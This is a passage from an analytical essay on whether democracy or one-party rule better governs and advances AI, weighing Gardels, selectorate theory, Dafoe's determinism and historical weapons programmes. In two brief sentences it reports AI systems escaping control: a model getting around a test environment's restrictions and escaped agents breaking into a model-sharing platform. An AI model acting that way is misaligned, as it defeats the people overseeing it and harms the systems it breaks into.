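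Supporters of a democratic lead would answer that the two are connected, because voters and judges can restrain an elected government. The article doesn't include that answer. Its question is harder to answer for people like Thiessen, whose case for an American lead would apply against any rival. But China also judges AI by who owns it. Chen treats the use of foreign AI products as a security risk, and the government blocks ChatGPT. China also isn't a typical developing country in AI, since only the United States produces more notable models.

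### Gardels's argument for one-party control

In *Why China Will Rule AI*, Gardels (2026), who edits the American magazine Noema, agrees with Amodei that the political system matters, but thinks open societies have the worse system for governing AI. He uses "rule" to mean "govern". His argument is about who can control frontier AI, so it would still apply if American models remained the best.

Gardels starts from Moisés Naím's 2013 book *The End of Power*, which argued that power had become easier to get, harder to use and easier to lose. Gardels thinks this is true in the West but not in China, where the Party's power is hard for others to get, easy to use and almost impossible to lose. In the West, he says, scientists and religious leaders warn about AI with no effect. Legislators are slow, and when the heads of AI companies ask for regulation, people suspect them of trying to form a cartel.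 The American president dismisses the worries as a "hoax". Gardels concludes that the West has "no core institution or vested authority" able to control AI, and that the most it can hope for is a pause by the companies themselves. He thinks the Chinese government has that authority, and he expects it to stop any superintelligent machine that threatens the Party's dominance.

The Party has shown that it can restrain powerful companies. In November 2020, regulators stopped the finance company Ant Group's stock market launch two days before it was due. The launch would have been the largest in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators in a speech.

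But Gardels underestimates what open societies can do when they agree on a danger. In 1946 Congress gave the US government a monopoly over the material used in nuclear weapons. Washington has stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, at great cost to the company. The European Union and California have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess catastrophic risks. Americans don't agree that AI needs stricter limits, but an election or a serious accident could change that.

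The Party's authority over companies also does not guarantee control over AI systems. It can close a laboratory, but nobody yet has a reliable way to make a very capable model obey. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. China's support for open-weight models makes control harder, because no government can recall every copy of a published model.

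### How the Party might use its authority

If the Party's authority made AI safer, Chinese companies should be at least as careful as American ones. According to Anthropic, three of 13 Chinese laboratories had published safety tests, which suggests that Chinese companies are less careful. But this is weak evidence about how much they test, because a company can test a model without publishing the results. Regulators may have seen unpublished results through China's system of security assessments and official filing, which the government has promised to improve under AI+. The figure also predates the 2026 guidelines on agents. It is better evidence that outsiders can't check what Chinese companies do. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, but the government has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocates. Without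 published results or independent monitors, Gardels's argument depends on supervision that almost nobody outside the Chinese state can observe.

The supervisors may not know enough either. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that autocracies are bad at finding out about their own mistakes. Democratic governments learn, though imperfectly, from elections, newspapers and opposition parties when a policy is failing. People in an autocracy risk punishment for reporting bad news, so they keep quiet or invent good news. China built an online disease-reporting system after the SARS outbreak of 2003, but local officials in Wuhan did not use it when Covid appeared there. They punished a doctor who had warned of a SARS-like disease, and kept telling Beijing that there were no new cases until important political meetings were over.

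Farrell and colleagues think machine learning could make this worse. An AI system trained on arrest records learns whom the police already suspect, and one trained on censored posts learns what people dare to write. If leaders take the output of such systems as an objective picture of the country, they see their own assumptions confirmed. Democracies also use biased AI, but the people it harms can protest.

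A year later, in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) called these arguments "plausibility claims" and reported a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. He found that self-censorship made the posts poor training data for an automated censor, because they contained too little of what people might write in a crisis. Adding more of the same data barely helped, but accuracy improved significantly when he added posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where they could write more freely.

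Yang's result supports the theory but also suggests that a government can get round the problem by collecting data from freer countries. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes another way, in which the Chinese state leaves people enough freedom online for the central government to learn from what they write, while stopping the internet from becoming a means of liberation. Poor feedback also need not bring down a regime, since the Party has ruled for decades with whatever information it had.

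Wuhan is a closer parallel for AI safety than Weibo. A provincial official with a 90% adoption target has a reason to hide an accident involving AI, and Beijing might hear of it late. In July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the company publicly described the attack and its investigation. Gardels could reply that knowing about an accident does little good if nobody can act on it. A government needs both information and the authority to act, and China seems to be short of information while the United States seems to be short of authority.

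Even a well-informed Party might use its authority mainly to protect itself. Gardels half accepts this when he writes that in China, "human alignment" of AI, which normally means making it act as people intend, "equals ideological alignment with the Party". Some limits on AI would serve both rulers and the public. Party leaders would die with everyone else if AI wiped out humanity, so they have good reason to take Qiushi's warning seriously. But limits on what a chatbot may say about Tiananmen Square protect only the rulers, and where AI helps the police find critics of the government, the Party gains from having no limits at all. A surveillance system that worked perfectly would still be "under human control", as Xi demands. Amodei's greatest fear about China is AI that does exactly what the Party wants, and a government that was very good at controlling AI would make that outcome more likely.

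## The case that technology, competition and institutions outweigh ideology

Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI, and Gardels thinks a one-party state can govern it better, but both expect the outcome to depend on the political system. Other scholars give less weight to a government's ideology. The structural view is that technology and competition push all regimes towards similar choices. The institutional view is that a government's conduct depends on who can check or remove its leaders, and that its success depends on how well the country adopts new technology, the subject of Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory.

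If the structural view is right, claim C is false. If the institutional view is right, Washington and Beijing might use an AI lead very differently, but the difference would come from American courts and elections rather than American beliefs.

### Technologies that suit some kinds of politics

In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner described two ways a technology can be political. One is that people build their aims into its design. Winner's example was the New York planner Robert Moses, who supposedly built low bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches to block buses carrying poor and Black passengers. Critics have since pointed out that the state banned buses from those roads anyway.

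Winner's other claim, which matters more for AI, is that some technologies require a particular political arrangement, or fit one much better than others, whoever builds them. A country with atomic bombs needs a strict, secretive chain of command. Solar panels suit small, self-governing communities, but a dictator could use them too.

The nuclear bomb is a good example of technology shaping who holds power. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but the president alone can order a nuclear launch, without approval from Congress or the courts. This arrangement began as a way to keep generals from controlling the bomb, and it has been hard to change because missiles arrive in about half an hour. So the weapon explains much of the president's sole authority, although the democratic principle of civilian control of the military also played a part.

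Nobody has shown which political arrangement suits AI best. Amodei worries that AI helps autocrats by replacing soldiers and police. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that in the long run AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because AI agents may break the law or act against the regime, and because automation will leave rulers with many unemployed, angry citizens. But an elected government would have both problems too. And if Amodei is right that machines can replace the police, angry citizens are less of a danger to a dictator.

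### How competition selects technologies

Even if a technology suits one kind of politics, a country could refuse to use it. In his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, tried to explain why such refusals tend not to last. Technological determinism is the idea that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society more than people's choices do. Many historians and sociologists of technology had rejected it because, when they studied closely how inventors and officials made decisions, they found people with competing ideas and many dead ends.

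In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Dafoe replied that a pattern can be real on a large scale even if nobody can see its cause up close. Someone who noticed that the tides follow the Moon would have been right before anyone understood gravity. The cause he proposes for patterns in technology is military and economic competition, which works in three steps:

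1. Variation: governments make different choices about a new technology. Some adopt it, and others ban or ignore it, perhaps because of their beliefs.
2. Advantage: the technology makes some of the adopters richer or better armed.
3. Imitation or defeat: the other countries copy them, or lose land, trade or independence to them.

After enough rounds of competition, the surviving states have similar technology, even though each chose independently at the start. *How competition drove social complexity* uses similar reasoning to explain how large states arose.

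Wars are rare, so governments usually act before anyone defeats them. This makes the theory hard to test, because a government that arms itself because it fears defeat looks much like one that arms itself because it believes in military greatness.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. In the 1600s the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers, shut out most foreigners and brought gunmaking under central control. Dafoe exaggerates when he says Japan lost the technology, since farmers kept using matchlock guns to scare animals off their crops. But Japanese weapons changed little in two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and heavy guns to demand trade, and he returned with more ships the next year. Reformers overthrew the shogunate in 1868, and Japan copied Western armies and factories so quickly that it defeated Russia in 1905.

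Competition left Japan a lot of freedom in other matters. Japan needed steamships and a modern army, but it didn't need to become a liberal democracy, and its 1889 constitution kept sovereignty with the emperor. Similarly, competition might force every large country to build AI weapons but still let each government decide whom it watches at home.

Economic competition can also override a democracy's preferences. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government. The cost became hard to bear around the First World War, and in 1926 Parliament set up a national grid.

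This process is slow when the advantage is small. If two economies start out the same size and one grows a percentage point faster each year, it will be twice as big as the other after about 70 years. If it grows ten points faster, that takes about seven years. North Korea has been far poorer than South Korea for half a century but has survived with its own nuclear weapons and China's help. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot. Governments today therefore have more room to act on their beliefs than Japan's did in 1853, unless AI makes the advantage much larger.

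### Why two rivals might race whatever they believe

Game theory can explain a race between countries without reference to ideology. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use payoffs for two countries to set out the reasoning they think motivates the race to artificial general intelligence. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does and whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

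Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these payoffs don't describe AI, because racing raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt the winner too, and because a country can influence whether its rival races. If the risk of catastrophe cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, each country would do best to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. The outcome would then depend on trust, and ideology could matter again, because an American government and a communist party might not believe each other's promises.

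Similar races happen inside countries. *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, a February 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, describes how people use AI to write comments on proposed regulations, and officials respond by using AI to read them. Mass-produced comments were a problem before chatbots. When the US communications regulator asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, broadband companies arranged millions of fraudulent ones, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions for the other side. A legislature can regulate these domestic races, but no legislature has authority over both the United States and China.

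### Nuclear and biological weapons

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had opposed ideologies but built similar nuclear arsenals. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in 1986. Both countries put warheads on bombers, submarines and land-based missiles.

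China had a communist government and, for part of the Cold War, was an enemy of both the United States and the Soviet Union. Yet for decades it kept only a few hundred warheads, as democratic Britain and France did. What a country could afford and what it wanted the weapons for predicted the size of its arsenal better than its ideology did. China's restraint also suggests that competition required some nuclear weapons, but not as many as 40,000.

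The superpowers diverged on biological weapons. The United States had developed germ weapons since the Second World War, but President Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them and then expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992.

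The United States gave up biological weapons partly because Nixon's advisers thought they were unreliable on a battlefield and added little for a country with nuclear weapons. The advisers also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. This fits the structural view, which predicts that countries will converge only where a weapon gives a real advantage. But the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, so the same reasoning should have led it to stop.

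Ideology doesn't explain the timing. The United States was a democracy throughout the quarter-century when it developed germ weapons, and nothing in Marxism-Leninism called for them. Ideology may have mattered by creating distrust, since some Soviet officials assumed the Americans were lying and had hidden their programme.

Secrecy and institutions explain Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention better than ideology does. The convention had no inspections, and no Soviet newspaper or legislator could investigate an army laboratory. In the United States, after thousands of sheep died in 1968 near an army nerve gas test site in Utah, journalists and members of Congress began asking about the country's chemical and biological weapons. American institutions didn't prevent all cheating. The CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that Nixon's orders required it to destroy, but in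 1975 a Senate committee found out and questioned the agency's director in public.

Still, Nixon made the decision himself after an internal review, and no court or vote in Congress forced him to. Comparing only two countries also can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of institutions, because one-party rule in the Soviet Union produced both. Probably the weapons' low military value left both governments free to choose, and the Soviet system then let a programme grow that no outsider could question. If AI follows the same pattern, rivals will converge on the applications that are most useful in war, and domestic politics will matter more for the rest.

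### Rulers and the people they depend on

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, set out selectorate theory, an institutional theory that assumes a ruler simply wants to stay in power and derives a government's policies from the number of supporters its leader must keep. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of becoming one of those supporters, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader can't do without. Bill Clinton won in 1992 with 43% of the vote, and needed just over 38% to beat George Bush. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult had a vote, but his winning coalition was the Republican Guard and his own clan.

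A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, or with public goods, such as hospitals and the rule of law, which benefit everyone. Suppose a leader can spend $1 million either on bribes or on a clinic worth $100 to each citizen. With 50 essential supporters, each bribe is $20,000, far more than the clinic is worth to them. The bribes shrink to $1 each if the leader needs a million supporters. The clinic becomes the better way to keep supporters loyal once the leader needs more than 10,000 of them.

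The size of the coalition relative to the selectorate also affects loyalty. If a dictator needs 1,000 supporters and could replace them from a pool of 10 million people, a supporter who defects will probably have no place in the next government, so supporters stay loyal even when policy is terrible. In a democracy, someone who changes sides has about an even chance of being in the next winning coalition, so leaders must compete by offering better policies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that civic-mindedness is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for success in public policy.

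Leopold II, whose rule in the Congo is one of their examples, comes close to a test of this. As king of Belgium, he had to work with an elected parliament, which widened the vote and restricted child labour. From 1885 he was also the personal ruler of the Congo, where he depended on a small private army. His agents there used forced labour and mutilation to collect rubber, and millions of people died. The two governments were very different, although the same man presided over both with the same beliefs. The test is imperfect because racism towards Africans was among the beliefs of the time and probably contributed to the difference.

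Checks on a ruler protect the people who can use them, and the Congolese had no vote in Belgium. This is a problem for the democratic-lead view, because American presidents need American votes, and selectorate theory gives little reason to expect one to use an AI lead to benefit people abroad.

Statistical evidence supports the theory, and some of it comes from the people who developed the theory. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) tested how well their measure and eight common measures of regime type accounted for 30 measures of government policy. Coalition size generally did better, including among democracies alone and among autocracies alone.

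But coalitions are hard to measure. China's might be the Politburo, which has about two dozen seats, or several hundred senior officials and generals, or the Party's 100 million members. The diversity of a regime's supporters also affects how long it survives, according to a 2025 paper summarised by V-Dem, a Swedish research institute. And comparing the United States with China can't show whether coalition size or regime type explains a difference between them. In the 2001 data, the two measures had a correlation of 0.9995 among the most democratic and most autocratic countries, compared with 0.63 among those in between.

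Selectorate theory mostly takes the size of the coalition as given. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2023) explains how checks on power develop. In the model, elites build up the state while ordinary people build up their ability to organise against it. The state stays weak if society starts out much stronger than the elite, and becomes despotic if the elite starts out much stronger. When the two are well matched, each has to keep investing to keep up with the other, and both become more capable.

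Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay where she is. According to MIT News's account of their book *The Narrow Corridor*, Europe reached the balance partly by luck, while Chinese rulers had begun to build a much more powerful state by the fourth century BC. On this theory, the balance can still tip in a democracy, for example if AI greatly improved government surveillance and gave citizens nothing comparable.

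Institutions may also influence which technologies a country develops. In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) offers a framework in which a society divides resources partly through its choice of technology. For example, if workers had enough say, companies might build more AI that helps workers and less that monitors them. That would weaken the structural view, which treats the technology as largely the same for everyone.

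### The reply that belief sustains the checks

Supporters of a democratic lead can answer that institutions work only because people believe in them. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and the press, yet Stalin's Great Terror began at about the same time. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court, which has no army to enforce its rulings, ordered President Nixon to hand over his secret tapes. He obeyed, and resigned about two weeks later.

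*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) supports this reply, arguing that shared values sustain democratic institutions and that democracies can slide towards authoritarianism when those values erode. Acemoglu and Robinson partly agree. In their theory, as Liberal Currents' *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty* explains, keeping a state under control takes both legislatures and norms, such as a readiness to protest against abuses.

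A selectorate theorist could explain Nixon's obedience by self-interest, but that explanation also relies on belief. Congress was already moving to impeach him, and defying the court would have made his removal almost certain because members of Congress and their voters cared whether a president obeyed the courts.

But political institutions can work before most citizens believe in them. West Germany became a democracy in 1949 under Allied supervision, four years after Nazi rule ended. When the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba surveyed West Germans in 1959, only 7% said they were proud of their political institutions, compared with 85% of Americans. The courts and elections worked for years before most Germans took pride in them, although Allied troops were there to protect the new state.

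The reply is therefore partly right. Over decades, people's beliefs probably do affect whether checks on power survive. But the important belief is that power should have limits, and it has to be common among citizens, judges and soldiers. A government's professed ideology is poor evidence of how common that belief is, because leaders can keep praising freedom while they weaken the courts.

### What each view predicts about AI

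The views make different predictions, and the most revealing case would be a democracy that lost its checks but kept its official beliefs.

| View | AI weapons | Surveillance at home | A democracy that loses its courts and free elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Rivals soon adopt the same useful weapons | Governments with similar tools and similar threats use them in similar ways | Its use of AI changes little |
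| Institutional | Governments accept more limits where legislatures and journalists can question them | Use depends on whether courts and voters can stop it | It starts to use AI as autocracies do |
| Democratic-lead, if ideology matters in itself | Democracies give up some useful weapons that autocracies adopt | Democracies watch people less, even where the law allows more | Its leaders' beliefs still restrain them |

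The structural predictions hold only while the leader has serious rivals. The Tokugawa could control guns for so long because they had defeated their rivals at home and the sea protected them from foreigners. A country would have even more freedom if its lead were large enough to dominate everyone else, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first country to build superintelligence would get such an advantage. If that belief is correct, competition would push the United States and China towards similar choices until one of them won, but would no longer constrain the winner. The structural view is therefore more convincing for a lead of three to seven months than for the much larger one that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic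 want.

On the institutional view, Amodei's point about soldiers and police applies to everyone else a state depends on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve people largely because states need people's work and support, and that AI could reduce that need under any regime.

Revenue from a few highly automated AI companies might affect governments in roughly the way oil revenue does. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that a government's response to a threat of revolution depends partly on where its money comes from. Governments with income that needs little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, are more likely to become more repressive, while those that rely on their citizens' work are more likely to offer better public services and more democracy. But Norway was already a stable democracy when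 it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, so much may depend on how strong a country's checks on government are before the money arrives.

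## Whether a country's political system helps or hinders it in AI

Altman credits the American lead in AI to the freedom the country's companies and researchers have. Others think autocracies have the advantage because they can direct money, collect data and build power plants without much opposition. Both views hold that a country's political system affects whether it leads in AI. If democracy itself produces better AI, the United States can expect to stay ahead as long as it stays democratic, but if its lead comes from chips and money, it could lose that lead without any change in its politics.

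### How each system might help

The usual argument that democracy helps a country in AI starts with open inquiry. Researchers make progress partly by finding mistakes in each other's work, which is easier when nobody risks punishment for contradicting an official. Free countries also attract talented foreigners. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, found in 2023 that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 leading American AI companies. Private investors can back ideas that a ministry would reject, and founders take more risks if they trust the courts to stop the government from seizing what they build.

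But some autocracies have these advantages, and some democracies lack them. The United Arab Emirates is an autocracy, and foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of its population. Japan is a democracy, but in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding lists its reluctance to admit foreign talent among the reasons it fell behind the United States in using computers. China has private capital too. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund.

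The case for autocracies is that the state can direct innovation, supply data and act quickly. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage* argues that the Emirates' government used state power to drive innovation, and that surveillance creates steady demand for AI in autocracies. The University of Bremen's *New paper on the impact of surveillance and big data on innovation* describes a theory in which the state in effect subsidizes companies by giving them surveillance data that they would otherwise have to buy or collect.

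China's advantage is easiest to see in construction. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told the Senate that China added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. He put China's spare capacity at 80 to 100%, compared with about 15% on American regional grids. But a democracy can build quickly too when a company is determined enough. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI built a data centre with 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months.

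State direction can also waste a lot of money. HSMC, a company supported by local government in Wuhan, promised a chip factory costing nearly $20 billion, but it ran out of money and dismissed its staff in 2021 without having made chips for sale. Ding argues in an interview with The Wire China that central planners find it hard to keep up with a technology that changes direction quickly. A government planning for AI in about 2021 would have planned around computer vision, and three years later it would have planned around language models. He thinks China has gained from leaving many decisions to provinces and cities, which it can do without becoming a democracy.

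### Comparisons across many countries

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that democracy helps an economy. The economists followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and counted 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back. Dictatorships often fall during recessions, which leave new democracies poor for their first few years and make democracy look worse for growth than it is. To correct for this, the economists compared countries that became democratic with countries that had similar recent growth but stayed undemocratic. After 25 years, the new democracies were about 20% richer per head than they would otherwise have been.

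Something else might still have caused both the democracy and the growth. Democracy tends to spread in regional waves, and a wave among a country's neighbours is less likely to reflect that country's own economic prospects. The economists therefore also estimated democracy's effect using only the changes that such waves predicted, which gave about 25%. The gains seemed to come from more investment, better schooling and health care, economic reforms and less unrest, though the evidence for these causes was weaker.

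An extra 20% over 25 years amounts to about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. In an interview with MIT News, Acemoglu said that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years. Even if the result applies to AI, it would make little difference over the two years of Anthropic's scenarios. Democracy also explains only a small part of why some countries are rich. Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) points out that average income in the study was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 elsewhere. A 20% increase would raise the lower figure only to about $2,490. Income per head is also a poor guide to who leads in AI, since Switzerland is richer than China by that measure but behind it in AI.

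Research from LSE finds that democracies innovate more on average, but that China and Vietnam innovate much more than this trend predicts. *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) compared experts' ratings of academic freedom with patents in 157 countries between 1900 and 2015. When academic freedom rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary across countries and years, patent applications were 41% higher two years later. Citations of a country's patents, a rough sign of their quality, were 29% higher after five years.

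To check that academic freedom was the cause, Audretsch and colleagues also estimated its effect using only the differences in freedom that countries' levels of democracy could predict. This method works only if democracy affects patents through academic freedom alone, which is unlikely because independent courts also protect inventors. China is a large exception to the pattern. It scored below 0.25 out of 1 for academic freedom in 2021, but its patent office has received more applications than any other since 2011. Chinese governments paid people to file patents, so the count exaggerates how inventive the country is, but China would probably still be an exception without those payments.

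Full democracies published 66% of the world's scientific papers in 2006 and 22% in 2024, while the share from authoritarian countries rose from 13% to 36%, according to *Most science is published from countries lacking in democracy* (Ioannidis and Baas, 2026). The fall is partly due to reclassification, because the democracy index used in the paper now rates the United States and France as flawed democracies. But the combined share of the countries that were full democracies in 2006 still fell from 66% to 36%. China, which was authoritarian throughout, went from 186,000 papers to 1.13 million. Across all countries, changes in democracy did not correlate with growth in papers. These figures measure the amount of research better than its value, since a paper can be trivial.

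There is much less research on regime type and AI itself. Tina and Abdeljawad, in *Political stability and AI innovation*, studied 39 countries from 2013 to 2021 and found more AI innovation in more stable ones. An autocracy can be very stable, so this finding doesn't favour either system. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) found that the relationship between AI patents and robot patents varies widely by country. It suggests that the balance between public research and private innovation may be one reason, but it doesn't test the effect of democracy.

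Public opinion could give autocracies some advantage. Kiss and Rosa-García's *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, which used surveys from 47 countries in 2024 and 2025, found that people in more democratic countries trusted AI less and were less willing to accept it, even after adjusting for social and demographic differences. But people under an autocracy may hesitate to say in a survey that they distrust a technology their government promotes. None of this research measures whether democracies build better AI models, which would be hard to measure because only a few countries have ever built a frontier model.

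### How Chinese police helped AI companies

The most detailed evidence that autocracy can help AI comes from facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China with records of almost three million government contracts and software registrations by 7,837 facial-recognition companies. They asked whether AI helped local governments prevent unrest, and whether the governments' purchases then helped the companies innovate.

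The economists first found that police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of government below the province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Some other local change, such as a growing economy, might have caused both. So they looked at unrest they could predict from the weather on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it has little to do with a police department's plans for buying software. The effect was larger when they measured unrest this way.

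Weather that normally made unrest more likely had less effect in prefectures where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. This suggests that the cause was police use of the technology rather than local wealth or a general enthusiasm for AI.

The companies also gained. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and some of these were for commercial customers. The company was also three times as likely to start exporting, although the economists found only 176 export deals in total. Police contracts bring in money and can also give a company access to huge amounts of data. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could cover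 at least 30 million people. A company that improves its software on such a system can use what it learns in products for shops.

Beraja and colleagues compared places and companies within China, so their results can't show how much AI China would have produced under an elected government. They don't claim that China's AI industry grew mainly out of repression, and they describe most of the new products as small inventions. Democracies also help companies by buying from them and funding their research. For example, the Pentagon's research agency paid for much of the early work on the internet.

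Their result may not apply to language models. Cameras record people's faces regardless of their political views, but self-censorship leaves gaps in written data, as Eddie Yang found with Weibo posts. For a general-purpose chatbot the loss is probably small, because Chinese companies can also train on foreign text. Their data advantage is small too, since American companies can use much of the same text. The police data that helped Chinese companies recognise faces does little to help them build today's most advanced models.

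### When rulers decide what scientists may believe

The Soviet Union shows how badly ideology can damage a science. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, claimed he could change crops permanently by treating their seeds with cold and damp, and he dismissed genetics as bourgeois. His promise of quick harvests appealed to Stalin. Nikolai Vavilov, a geneticist who had built one of the world's largest seed collections, opposed Lysenko and died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told the agricultural academy that the Party's Central Committee had approved his views. Universities dismissed geneticists and laboratories closed. Soviet genetics began to recover only after Nikita Khrushchev, Lysenko's last protector, fell from power in 1964.

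Soviet physics nearly suffered the same fate. Party philosophers planned a conference in early 1949 to condemn parts of relativity and quantum mechanics, but the government cancelled it. By one account, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, had warned the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria that without those theories there would be no bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, using a design its spies copied from the Americans. Within a few months, the same rulers, with the same official philosophy, had crushed one science and protected another, most likely because they knew they needed physics for a weapon.

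Nazi Germany had a movement for "German physics", led by the Nobel Prize winners Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who rejected relativity as Jewish. In 1937 an SS newspaper attacked Werner Heisenberg for defending Einstein's theories, but Heinrich Himmler cleared him the next year. The movement kept Heisenberg from getting a professorship in Munich, but never took control of the whole field. Germany lost far more through its racial laws. Hans Bethe, who had Jewish ancestry, lost his post at Tübingen in 1933 and went on to run the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its atomic bombs.

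Autocracies can also do very well at a goal their leaders choose. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 and put the first person into orbit in 1961. Ding thinks the Soviet system was good at missions like Sputnik but bad at spreading new technology, such as computers, through the economy. A similar weakness would be serious in AI if the benefits depend on wide adoption, but less so if they depend mostly on a few very large training runs.

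China comes closest to an experiment, because its ideas about science changed while the same party stayed in power. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) describes how Mao put ideology above science and closed schools and universities during the Cultural Revolution. Deng made science and technology central to his plans for farming, industry and defence. In 1984, six years after Deng came to power, engineers founded the country's first private computer company, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a small laboratory for pattern recognition, an early branch of AI. Yet even Mao protected some weapons research, and China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, a year into the Cultural Revolution.

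These cases support claim A in one respect, because they show that rulers' beliefs about science can matter a great deal and can change while the type of regime stays the same. Democracies make it harder for one person's belief to ruin a field across a whole country. From 1925 to 1967, Tennessee banned its state schools from teaching human evolution, but biologists elsewhere in the United States continued their work. Democracies can still drive out people they need. In 1950 the American government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

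No major government now has a doctrine that conflicts with machine learning the way Lysenko's conflicted with genetics. China's 2023 rules on chatbots require them to uphold "core socialist values", which restricts what a model may tell the public about Tiananmen Square but does not forbid any method of training it. The Chinese and American governments both want AI badly enough to protect the people who build it, as Stalin protected his physicists. If ideology slows AI research in either country, it will probably do so by driving people away. Chemistry World's *Academic freedom slides globally, as it takes a nosedive in the US* reports that academic freedom has declined in 50 countries over the past decade, with a marked fall in the United States. Talented researchers have less reason to choose American universities if those universities lose the freedom that made them attractive.

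### Why the American lead doesn't settle the question

The American lead over China is weak evidence for claim A, because the two countries differ in many ways besides regime type, and two cases are too few to show which difference matters. If 50 democracies and 50 autocracies had frontier models, researchers could compare the ones with similar wealth, chips and electricity, but most countries of either type build no frontier models. The two that do have the world's largest economies, which suggests that economic size matters more than regime type.

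American companies have more money and far more computing power. Chhabra says the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies probably make about a hundred times as many of them. China has more electricity and produces far more science and engineering graduates. A lead of a few months is the net result of all these differences, so it is consistent with the political system having a large effect, no effect, or even an effect in China's favour.

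The chip advantage also depends heavily on other countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips that American companies design, South Korean companies make much of the memory, and Japan supplies chemicals and equipment. All four countries are democracies today, and Anthropic presents this network as an achievement of democracies. But in South Korea and Taiwan, the industry started with help from authoritarian governments and flourished after both became democratic. Samsung entered the chip business in 1974, when South Korea was a dictatorship, and Taiwan's government helped found TSMC in February 1987, five months before it lifted martial law.

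The timing also gives claim A little support. In the index that Ioannidis and Baas use, the United States dropped from a full to a flawed democracy in 2016. American companies built all of today's leading language models after that. This is weak evidence against claim A, because political decline may take decades to affect research, but it counts against the idea that small changes in democracy quickly change who leads in AI.

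### Export controls and the ways round them

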